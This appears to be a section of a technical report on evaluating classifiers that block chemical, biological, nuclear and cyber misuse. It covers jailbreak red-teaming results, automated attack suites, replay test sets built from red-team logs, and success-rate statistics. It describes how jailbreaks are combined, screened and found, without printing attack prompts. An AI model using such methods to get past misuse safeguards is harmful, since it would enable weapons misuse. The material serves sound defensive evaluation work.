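In the earlier system, the expert spent the 10 minutes finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability, so a fixed list of known attacks could have exposed it. The later system required a new jailbreak, which took 7 hours. That is real progress, but a classifier that lasted only 7 hours would still fail the sourdough requirement, which allows a skilled jailbreaker 40 hours.

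Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and another expert might have needed three hours or twenty. The Institute expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack. It also cautions that a model's compliance with harmful requests doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

Protection also varied within a single model. The Institute's experts needed much more time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse than for other kinds of misuse. One reason is that developers may add a monitoring model for only one category of harm. Another is that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying ordinary users. Even within a category, some systems answered certain malicious requests without a jailbreak. An evaluator should therefore send every target question in plain words before asking anyone to attack the system.

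A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of malicious request, so the figure isn't specific to CBRN classifiers. It is still a reason to test each new model, even if its predecessor did well.

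### How FAR.AI built its suite

Expert searches are hard to compare because the experts try different things on each system. For the *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI instead ran the same 1,500 prepared attacks against four companies' flagship models. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro at the end of June 2026, and Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in mid-July.

The team began with 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from published research, public code and online forums, and wrote software that could combine them in more than 100 million ways. The software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500, favouring techniques that tend to work. The red teamer had to spread these choices evenly across the main kinds of attack and didn't tailor them to any one model.

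FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and the other half were more general and had an obvious harmful purpose.

Trying every attack on every request would have taken about 2.2 million exchanges across the four models. FAR.AI avoided most of them by screening the attacks in three stages, separately for each model and domain.

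| Stage | Requests in each domain | Share that had to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 50% |
| 2 | 24 | 50% |
| 3 | 72 | 75% |

The first stage needed only 240,000 exchanges, and few attacks went further. Screening on eight requests can discard a good attack by chance, but the risk is small. If an attack works on 75% of requests and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 3% chance of working on fewer than four of the eight. An evaluator with a limited budget could use the same method to choose which attacks to test fully.

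FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it passed the third stage in at least one domain. This is a lower standard for breadth than the name suggests, since a jailbreak that worked only for cyberattacks would count.

### What the suite found

The four models fell into two very different groups.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
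| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,000 |

The red teamer's experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 2%. Random search alone would have ranked the two models correctly but greatly understated how easy they were to break.

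The expert and the random search were most successful in the same domains, and FAR.AI concludes that the expert exploited known weak points more effectively without uncovering new ones. But the expert had to use the same 67 techniques as the random search, so the comparison can't show what the expert would have found if free to invent an attack.

Results for successive versions of Grok show why an evaluator should report each domain separately. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

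The cost estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what a real attacker would spend. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the launch announcement, makes the cheapest attacks sound broader than they were. It describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. In the paper, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak that works in at least one domain, and most of the jailbreaks found by random search worked in only one. For cyberattacks alone, the estimate was $24.

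The $14,000 figure needs even more care because FAR.AI found no jailbreak to price. It is a statistical lower bound, meaning that an attacker would probably have to spend at least that much on random search to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The bound depends on the size of the test as well as the strength of the model, because a longer unsuccessful search would have raised it.

If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the share that would work could still be as high as about 0.3%, by the 3/n rule used earlier for grading errors. In a pool of 100 million combinations, that is up to 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The true number is probably much lower, because the 500 expert-guided attacks failed too, but the random search alone can't rule out a number that high.

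### The minimal standard and what a pass means

FAR.AI's minimal standard requires that no known or easily discovered version of the suite's jailbreaks can reliably get a model to give usable help in any of the five domains. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both failed this standard. The defences needed to meet it are already in wide use, so a developer whose model fails has left out available protection.

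A pass is much weaker evidence of security because the suite, though large and automated, is a static set of attacks. Some attacks include follow-up messages, but FAR.AI wrote these in advance and sent them regardless of how the model replied.

FAR.AI left out adaptive methods because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. FAR.AI acknowledges that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The suite therefore omits the attacks that would reveal most about Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. One omitted method is the automated attack in the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026), which got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5.

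Grading errors are another reason for caution about a count of zero. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand to check the AI graders. The graders wrongly counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. In biology, they missed about a third of the successes. If that rate held for every attack, even one that worked on all 72 biology requests would score about 67%, too low to count as universal.

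The misses can't be that evenly spread, since ten attacks on Grok 4.3 reached 75% in biology. Grok 4.5's improvement from ten to none could still be partly due to attacks that narrowly missed the threshold. FAR.AI argues that the errors don't change how the models compare, and with gaps this large it is probably right. But an evaluator should have people read the answers from the attacks that came closest before relying on a count of zero.

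The threshold hides partial failures, such as an attack that worked on 70% of the biology requests. A developer using a suite like this should therefore also report how many requests the model answered under at least one attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results were less reassuring on BioTIER, a benchmark from the biosecurity evaluator SecureBio that measures whether a model refuses high-risk biology prompts and answers harmless ones. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, while the best models refuse over 90%.

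This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because a model could answer a third of the requests in a domain and still have no universal jailbreak by FAR.AI's definition. SecureBio may also class some prompts as high-risk that OpenAI has chosen to allow. An evaluator can tell these explanations apart by checking the answered prompts against the developer's list of restricted content. Answered prompts on the list are safeguard failures, while the rest reflect a disagreement about what the list should cover.

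### Comparisons that include newer models

FAR.AI's July results don't cover the models that OpenAI and Google released in November 2026. Gray Swan, a security company, includes several of them in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Gray Swan collects attacks through public red-teaming competitions and keeps its benchmark questions private so that they stay out of training data. Its chemical and biological benchmarks measure the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards.

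| | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates look low, but an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt at biological misuse had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra in 24 attempts would be

1 − (1 − 0.029)²⁴ ≈ 51%

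Against Gemini 4 Neon, 11 attempts would be enough for the same odds. Real attempts aren't independent, because some attacks are much better than others and some questions are much easier to get answered. If a few attacks account for most of the successes, someone who knows them would need far fewer attempts, and others might need far more.

One success is also much less than a universal jailbreak, so Gray Swan's percentages and FAR.AI's counts measure different things. GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9% doesn't mean it is weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol, for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak.

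Gray Swan's competitions use human attackers, who can change their approach as they go. The testers don't know which model they are attacking, so a model's reputation can't influence how hard they try. In a competition in the second half of November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Such comparisons are good for finding unusually weak models but less useful for judging the strongest ones, since the average can be low even when one tester has found a reliable method.

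Broader indexes are even harder to apply to a CBRN classifier. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models' refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but a combined score can't show how well a model's safeguards work in one domain. An evaluator would need the separate result for CBRN requests.

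### Testing before release

Public leaderboards usually test a model as customers receive it. A developer can help outside testers learn more before release by giving them versions with some safeguards switched off.

SecureBio received several versions of the same model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One had its biological classifiers switched off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full set of safeguards planned for release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

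On one benchmark of hazardous biology tasks, the versions with full safeguards blocked every request. With the classifiers off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under the same conditions. A tester who saw only the full system would not have known that the classifiers provided almost all of the protection.

SecureBio received access on October 26, reported its preliminary findings four days later, and got updated versions on November 6. With its classifiers off, the updated model refused every request on the benchmark. The early report gave OpenAI time to fix the problem before it released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. If SecureBio had waited for its final report on November 13, OpenAI would have had four days to fix it.

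The fix matters because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, or OpenAI might switch them off for a trusted customer. But SecureBio's benchmark measured refusals of fixed requests, so it did not test resistance to adaptive attackers.

### What developers disclose

A system card may describe several kinds of outside test, only some of which are evidence about misuse classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on the model's biological and chemical capabilities and on its safeguards. Capability tests measure how much an unprotected model could help an attacker, so they can show that strong safeguards are necessary, but not that the developer has them.

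A respected tester's name can also mislead hasty readers about what was tested. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra lists the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research as outside evaluators of alignment, meaning whether the model itself behaves as its developers intend. Those evaluations are not evidence that the CBRN classifiers can withstand a jailbreak.

OpenAI says it is confident that GPT-6 Astra is more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol because of offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing. To judge how much the external testing adds, readers need to know the same details as for a bounty programme, and whether anyone attacked the system again after OpenAI fixed what the testers found. For the sourdough classifier, a useful disclosure might be: "Two outside specialists spent 80 hours each on version 3 with all safeguards running. One got six of the eight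 questions answered. We retrained the classifier, and the same specialist got two answered in another 40 hours."

Disclosures like this would be easier to compare if developers used the same format. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether biological safeguards work or to compare them across models. Until there is one, two developers can both truthfully report that outsiders tested their safeguards, even if one hired specialists for a month and the other ran a public benchmark for an afternoon.

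A system card also describes the safeguards as they were at launch. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) points out that a model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. SecureBio now runs BioTIER regularly on models from ten developers. Most results were stable between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless biology prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

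## Turning red-team attempts into a reusable test set

A red-team campaign leaves a log of everything the testers tried, often hundreds of thousands of attempts. The developer can later replay these attempts against a new version of the classifier for far less than another campaign would cost. The raw log makes a poor test set, though, because it is full of repeats, idle questions and attacks that would fail against any model.

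### Cleaning the log

The log should include each whole conversation, the target question, the classifier version, the time, and a code that identifies the tester without naming them. The tester's code is easy to forget and usually impossible to add later. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) collected 589,331 anonymous entries that nobody can group by person. Researchers can keep one person's attempts together only in a smaller set of 7,332 submissions, which links prompts to users.

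The next step is to remove duplicates. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which 839 people tried to hijack an AI email assistant. They sent 461,640 prompts, but only 208,095 were distinct. If the repeats stay in the test set, the attack success rate depends too much on the participants who repeated themselves most.

Exact matching misses duplicates that differ by a word or two. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) found in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* that some of their paid testers filled in the same template repeatedly. About 50 of roughly 300 testers produced 80% of the attacks. An evaluator can group similar prompts and count each group once. Keeping the version that got furthest is safer than picking one at random, because a small change in wording may have gotten the attack past the classifier.

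The red-team log will also contain off-topic requests. Harmless questions left in the test set would lower the attack success rate, because they never draw a harmful answer. When counting queries, Cunningham and colleagues excluded testers who were rarely blocked, but that rule is too crude for building a test set, where it is better to label each attempt separately. Abdelnabi and colleagues used a language model to decide whether each prompt was a real attack, and 198 of the 200 labels they checked by hand were correct.

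The evaluator then runs each remaining attempt against a helpful-only model and keeps those that draw a harmful answer, because an attempt that fails even there can't show whether the classifier works. When Sharma and colleagues built a set of chemical-weapons attacks, they also checked that disguising a question hadn't changed its meaning. They compared the answer to each disguised prompt with the answer to the plain question and dropped the prompt if the two had too little in common. This check removes softened questions like those that earned points in the bounty programme.

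A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so it makes sense to run each attempt several times before discarding it. The evaluator should also rerun the attempts when the main model changes, since a more capable model may give a harmful answer where its predecessor gave a useless one.

The test set should include attempts that the old classifier caught as well as those that beat it. In the email contest, about 29,000 distinct prompts made the assistant take the forbidden action, but only about 3,000 of them also got past the defences. On those 3,000 alone, the old defences would score zero, because the set would contain only attacks they had missed. Almost any replacement would then look like an improvement, even one that missed many of the 26,000 attacks that the old defences had caught.

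Finally, each attempt needs labels for its target question, the kind of attack and whether the answer was harmful. The measured success rate can depend heavily on the grader. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), one family of attacks had a 96.0% success rate when the grader only matched keywords and 2.7% when a language model followed detailed scoring instructions. Testers' own verdicts are a poor substitute. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 attacks that the testers had already rated, and agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect. An evaluator who saves the answers with the labels can regrade those answers later.

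### How the baseline changes the result

Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the prompts from their bounty programme against four versions of the system, without first removing the prompts that failed against the helpful-only model. The last column of the table shows each success rate divided by the helpful-only model's 16%, which estimates the success rate with those prompts removed.

| System | Success rate, all sampled prompts | Success rate, prompts that work on the helpful-only model |
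|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 16% | 100% |
| Model with refusal training | 14% | About 88% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% | About 13% |
| Refusal training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% | About 3% |

The middle column shows that 86% of the attacks failed against the model with refusal training, but 84% failed against a model with no safeguards, so refusal training made a difference of only two percentage points. The classifiers made a much larger difference. Both effects are easier to see in the last column.

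The baseline is probably so low, Sharma and colleagues suggest, because red teamers had softened many of the questions.

The red teamers had attacked only the system in the bottom row, which makes the other protected versions look stronger than they are. Someone facing refusal training alone would have had less need to soften the questions, and would probably have succeeded more than 14% of the time. The 2% for the input classifier is probably too low as well, because a tester who knew there was no output classifier could have concentrated on getting past the input classifier. Removing the output classifier would therefore probably raise the success rate by more than the measured 1.5 percentage points.

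### Why a random split fails

A developer may want to train on some of the attempts and test on the rest. Dividing them at random, the usual method in machine learning, works badly for red-team attempts because testers often send many slightly different versions of the same prompt.

Suppose someone attacking the sourdough ban sends three versions that differ by a few words. If one of them ends up in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other two is in the training set is

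1 − 0.2² = 96%

With ten versions it is practically certain. The classifier can then pass the test by recognising a prompt that it has almost seen before.

Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, measured how much the train-test split can affect a classifier's accuracy, using synthetic prompt injections, which hijack a model through planted text. With a random split, the classifier labelled every test example correctly, but 70.1% of those examples began with the same 50 characters as a training example. When Akhi kept three kinds of attack out of training and tested mainly on those, accuracy fell to 75.5%, compared with 66.0% for labelling every prompt an attack. Akhi built the examples from templates, so the drop may be smaller for attempts that people wrote.

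### Holding out kinds of attack or whole people

The two studies of Anthropic's classifiers avoided this problem in different ways. In 2025, Sharma and colleagues tested on 5,681 attempts that all used kinds of attack they had left out when generating disguised training examples. They assembled the attempts from published jailbreaks, ideas from internal red-teaming and automatic rewording, rather than just sampling the bounty log. This test produced the earlier figures of 86% without classifiers and under 5% with them.

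Keeping some attack techniques out of the training data tests whether a classifier can recognise a forbidden subject when it is disguised in an unfamiliar way. This split depends on someone deciding which attacks count as the same technique. If a held-out technique closely resembles one in the training data, the test is easier than it looks.

An attack can also be new to one classifier and familiar to another. The held-out techniques were new to the input classifier, but the output classifier classifies only the answers, which may look similar across techniques. The output classifiers did better on the held-out set than on the familiar attacks. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the held-out attacks also damaged the model's answers more often, which made the answers look more suspicious. Testing an output classifier on something new therefore requires checking that the answers are new as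 well.

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges from red teamers whose work they had never used for training. This keeps all of a person's near-identical attempts on the same side of the split without anyone having to classify them. It also resembles what happens when a new tester joins the programme. However, two testers may copy the same published jailbreak, so attacks seen in training can still appear in the test set.

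When the held-out set is chosen by tester, a few prolific testers can also dominate it. If one of them sent half the attempts, the result mostly measures how well the classifier handles that person's favourite method. The evaluator should therefore report results for each tester as well as the total.

Holding out testers is the better default for red-team logs, because it removes the most obvious leak and requires only a code identifying each tester. If there is enough data, the evaluator can also keep a few kinds of attack out of training, whoever sent them. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend splitting by team and by contest phase, which separates the teams from each other and earlier attacks from later ones. Under any of these rules, the developer should split the attempts before making reworded copies for training. Otherwise, reworded copies of test prompts can end up in the training data.

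Data from a single campaign may have a recognisable style that remains however the data are split. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 collections of attacks and harmless prompts and trained probes to distinguish the two. The AUC, which is the probability that a probe scores a random attack higher than a random harmless prompt, was 0.996 when the training and test data came from the same collections. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each collection in turn for testing. The share of wrongly ranked pairs therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

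Many of the collections contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so a probe could do well by recognising which collection a prompt came from. A classifier could do the same if a developer trained it on attacks from a bounty programme and harmless prompts from ordinary customers. Including harmless prompts written in the same style as the attacks would make that shortcut less useful, and testing the classifier on a different campaign would show whether it had relied on it.

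### Choices made on the test set

A test set also loses value when developers use it to make design choices. Cunningham and colleagues combined the scores of two classifiers with a weighted average:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are the two scores, and α is the weight on the first. For each pair of classifiers, they chose the α that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set, so the same weight might do slightly worse on new attempts. The difference is probably small for the pair that combined the probe with the Haiku 4.5 classifier, because equal weights did almost as well.

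*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* defends a similar choice by noting that it involved only one parameter. Another result in the paper shows what can happen with more options. The Google DeepMind team trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and used separate validation data to choose one. The probe that scored best on the test data often did much better there than the one they had chosen. If they had used the test data to choose, they would have reported the higher score without knowing whether the probe would do as well on other data.

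*Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tests filters for models that accept images. The researchers had used 100 harmful requests while making design decisions, so they treated those results as development figures. They then repeated the main comparison on another 100 requests that they had not used for any decision. A developer with a large log can do the same by setting aside a group of testers' attempts until the design is final.

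Cunningham and colleagues also counted an attack as defeated if the classifier flagged the answer at any point. A flag in the last sentence therefore counted as much as one in the first, even though the user would already have read most of the answer. They acknowledge that this may understate the attack success rate.

Sharma and colleagues measured how often their own system blocked an answer too late. The system blocked 96.7% of 10,000 saved attacks, but when they cut off each answer where the output classifier would have stopped it, 117 of the partial answers were still harmful. These late blocks were 1.17% of all attacks, compared with the 3.3% that the system never blocked. In the 2026 test, the best probe's attack success rate was about 1.4%. If late flags were as common there, the true rate would be nearly twice as high. Evaluators can avoid this by grading only the text that a user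 would have received.

The 2026 test also limited exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so it doesn't show how well the probe handles attacks that rely on very long inputs. Those attacks need a separate test.

### Replay bias

Even a clean, well-divided set favours a new classifier over the one the red teamers attacked. The red teamers kept adapting their prompts to the old classifier, so their attempts concentrate on its weaknesses. The new classifier may have different weaknesses that nobody has looked for. When the attempts are replayed, the new classifier faces only a fixed list of prompts, while the old one faced attackers who adapted to it.

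Sharma and colleagues caution that replaying the bounty programme's prompts against their improved classifiers introduces bias. They can't measure the size of that bias from their data, because doing so would require new attackers.

The email contest did have new attackers. After the first phase, Abdelnabi and colleagues strengthened the defences, including a classifier that reads the text of each email, and invited people to attack again. They later ran the defences on the successful attacks from both phases. An attack counted as successful if it made the assistant take the forbidden action, even if a defence caught it.

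| Defence | First-phase attacks caught | Second-phase attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original text classifier | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Updated text classifier | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Activation probe on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Language model acting as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The updated text classifier caught 67.8% of the replayed first-phase attacks, compared with 60.4% for the original. But it caught only 48.7% of the new attacks from people who faced the updated defences. The update was still worthwhile, because the original would have caught even fewer of these. Replay correctly showed which text classifier was better but greatly overestimated how well it would detect new attacks.

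Replay bias may not explain the whole drop. The organisers changed several defences at once and blocked close copies of earlier attacks, so participants had to try something different. The activation probe caught more of the second-phase attacks than of the first-phase attacks, so the new attacks weren't harder for every defence. The contest concerned hijacked emails, so the size of the drop can't be applied to a CBRN classifier.

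Replaying saved attacks can also rank two designs in the wrong order. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. On prompts made with existing jailbreaks, the team's chosen probe missed 2.41%, while an early design from an automated search missed 42.28%. On prompts that a language model had newly disguised, the chosen probe missed 42.46% and the early design 28.07%. The new prompts weren't adapted to either probe, so a change in the kind of attack was enough to reverse the ranking.

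Long conversations are also difficult to reuse because the tester's later messages respond to the old model's answers, and the new model may answer differently. If the evaluator replays those messages, they may make no sense, and the attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Running the classifier on the complete saved conversation avoids this problem but doesn't test it on the new model's answers. Both tests are worth running, with their results reported separately.

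### Training on attempts or saving them

Each attempt is useful for both training and testing, but training on it makes it much less useful as a test. Training on even a few examples can greatly improve detection. Akhi added 24 examples of two held-out kinds of attack to the training data, and detection on a test subset rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. A developer who has found a serious jailbreak in a released product should therefore train on it immediately, even if that means losing a good test item.

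Training on every red-team attempt won't necessarily help. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues trained models to refuse attacks that had succeeded, but the refusals didn't reliably generalize, for example from ordinary text to code. They also warn that poor-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse. Once a developer has enough examples of one attack method, another hundred are unlikely to help much with a different method.

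A reasonable compromise is to train on most attempts but hold out every attempt by some testers. The developer can still replay the training attempts to check that a fix still works, but should report those results separately from the held-out results. Attempts by new testers can replace the held-out set as it ages.

### Publishing or withholding the set

Publishing the attempts lets other researchers check results and build better defences without paying for their own campaign. Ganguli and colleagues released their 38,961 attacks partly for this reason, since the testers alone had cost at least $60,000. They listed arguments against release, including that someone could use the data to train a harmful model or exploit weaknesses in products already in use. They judged that the benefits were greater, but would have preferred a neutral forum to help them decide.

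Abdelnabi and colleagues also published their attacks and most of the defences, as they had told participants beforehand they would. Their follow-up shows why publishing attacks carries some risk. They gave a language model a summary of the successful techniques and had it write 500 new attacks. Nobody had refined these against either GPT-5.4-mini or GPT-5.2, but 90 worked on the first and 10 on the second.

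The case for withholding is much stronger for CBRN attempts. The email attacks had a harmless goal, whereas a CBRN log can contain both a working jailbreak and the dangerous answer it produced. Publishing the set would also weaken it as a test, because other developers could train on it. A developer can instead publish the number of attempts, the filtering and splitting rules, and the results for each broad kind of attack. Trusted outside evaluators could inspect the full set, and everyone else could check the method using a version on a harmless topic.

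### When to replay and when to recruit

Like other fixed lists, a replay set is best for finding regressions and comparing components. Sharma and colleagues recommend regression tests because a new system can become much weaker against one kind of jailbreak while improving overall. Suppose version 3 of the sourdough classifier misses 25 of 500 saved attempts and version 4 misses 15. If version 3 blocked 10 of those 15, and all 10 use the same kind of disguise, the developer should investigate before releasing version 4.

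Small differences between components aren't a safe basis for choosing one, because the ranking of the Gemini probes changed with the attacks. It is better to use replay to discard the clearly weak designs and then have people attack the few that remain.

To support a claim that the new classifier is robust, the evaluator needs new attacks from people who can study that version and adapt to it. For version 4 of the sourdough classifier, the evaluator could bring back the most successful testers from the last campaign and add some who have never seen the system. The returning testers can quickly check whether their old methods still work with small changes, and the newcomers are less likely to repeat those methods.

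## Measuring robustness and wrongly blocked requests

After a campaign, the evaluator has to summarize thousands of attempts in a few figures. Different ways of doing this can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders. Robustness figures also mean little without the false-positive rate, because a classifier that blocked every request would get a perfect robustness score.

### Attack success rates

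The attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study that reported a success rate of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an older one. For each harmful request, the study sampled 392 answers with the new jailbreak and graded the most promising one, but sampled only one answer with the older jailbreak. If each answer has even a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer in 392 tries is about 98%.

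Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often repeated sampling alone produces a harmful answer. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an openly available model, without any jailbreak, and sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached about 88%, with a slightly different grader, so much of its apparent success could have come from repeated attempts.

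An evaluator should report the attack success rate both for a single attempt and for as many attempts as the attacker described in the requirement could make.

Grading errors can also create differences between systems that are equally robust. If s is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures it wrongly passes, then on average

measured rate = t × s + f × (1 − s)

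Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the grader is 80% accurate on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the grader makes a different mix of errors on each system. In practice, one team found that its graders often misclassified a harmless behavior of Claude 2.1 as compliance, an error they rarely made with other models.

Attacks rarely succeed against a good classifier, so the grader's false alarms distort the measured success rate more. If 1% of attacks succeed, and the grader counts 90% of the successful attacks and 2% of the failed ones as successes, the measured rate is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend checking the grader separately on each system and each kind of jailbreak.

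### Breadth, frequency, time and cost

The number of target questions answered by the best attack is closer to what a weapons project would need, because it measures how far one person could get. But it is a maximum, so it can only rise as more reports arrive, and it is a fair comparison of two classifiers only if testers put similar effort into attacking each. It also leaves out how hard the attack was to find. The figure is six whether one tester needed 60 hours to get six answers or 30 testers each got six in an afternoon.

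Cunningham and colleagues mainly compared their four systems by the number of high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, because the systems had received very different numbers of queries. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability only if it answered at least six of the eight target questions with half the detail an unprotected model gives.

Dividing successes by attempts adjusts for the size of the campaign, but not all attempts are equally serious. A script that sends ten trivial variations of a failed prompt adds ten attempts with almost no chance of success. This lowers the success rate even though the classifier is no harder to break. Testers of the last two systems could query the model for free, which may have encouraged such attempts.

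Time to first success is useful when the requirement sets a limit in hours, but it leaves out everyone who worked and found nothing. The single high-risk vulnerability in the final 2026 system took 30 hours to discover, while the whole campaign took an estimated 1,736 hours. However, that total includes time spent by people who may never have had a realistic chance of success.

The fastest discovery also tends to come sooner when there are more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues note that their final system had the longest minimum discovery time of the four, at 30 hours. But that system had only one discovery, while the first system's minimum was the fastest of 13. If discovery times for both systems followed the same distribution, the final system's single time would still be longer than the first system's minimum in 13 cases out of 14.

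The average time to find a vulnerability avoids that problem but can give a different comparison from the vulnerability rate. The exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade had almost the same number of vulnerabilities per thousand attempts, but those in the cascade took less time to find, at 33 hours on average.

Cost per jailbreak combines labour and computing costs in one figure. It depends on what the attacker already has. FAR.AI's estimates, for example, assume that the attacker already has its software. The figure applies mainly to the first person to find a jailbreak, because copying a published one costs almost nothing.

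### The 2026 vulnerability counts

The table gives the results for all four systems. Cunningham and colleagues published the counts and refusal rates. For this report, we calculated the intervals and the probabilities that follow. The intervals are standard 95% Poisson intervals, which assume that vulnerabilities occur independently and at a steady rate.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per thousand attempts | 95% interval | Production traffic refused |
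|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 | 0.050% |

The final system's rate is about a quarter of the first system's, but all four intervals overlap. Suppose the first and final systems were equally weak. The final system received 22% of their combined attempts, so each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22% chance of turning up there. The chance of one or none doing so is

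0.78¹⁴ + 14 × 0.22 × 0.78¹³ ≈ 15%

A split this favourable to the final system would therefore occur by chance about 15% of the time. This probability depends heavily on a single report. It would have been about 4% if red teamers had found no vulnerability in the final system, and about 32% if they had found two.

More testing could have settled the question. If red teamers had also made 695,000 attempts on the final system and found four vulnerabilities, its rate would have been similar to the one observed, but chance alone would produce such a large difference between the systems only about 2% of the time.

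The three later systems all read the input and output together, and there is somewhat better evidence that this helps. These systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were as weak as the first system, a split at least this favourable would occur about 4% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the grouping was not planned before the results came in.

These intervals are too narrow because attempts by the same person aren't independent. Someone who finds a promising method may turn it into several reports. With 13 independent discoveries, the interval runs from about half the estimated rate to 1.7 times it. If five people had written all 13 reports, five would be a fairer count, and the interval would run from about a third of the estimate to 2.3 times it.

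The intervals also don't account for the new questions and rewards that Cunningham and colleagues introduced for the last two systems, or for differences between the protected models. Some of these changes probably made vulnerabilities easier to find and others harder, so even a clear difference in rates might not be due to the classifiers.

### What zero successes can show

When n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as p, where

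(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

This is the exact version of the 3/n rule, at 95% confidence. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a filter for AI agents' genome-writing plans, applies the same calculation to false positives. The filter refused none of 288 legitimate research plans, which gives an upper limit of 1.03% on the false-positive rate. Showing that the rate was below 1% would have taken 299 plans without a refusal. The plans also followed fixed templates, so the limit may not hold for requests that real researchers write.

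When every attempt by a red team fails, the upper limit on the success rate depends on whether the evaluator counts attempts or people. Suppose 40 people make 100,000 attempts on the sourdough classifier and all of them fail. Counting attempts gives an upper limit of 0.003%, while counting people gives about 7%. The second figure is usually safer to report, because one person's attempts tend to succeed or fail together. At that limit, up to 70 in every 1,000 similar people might break the classifier with similar effort.

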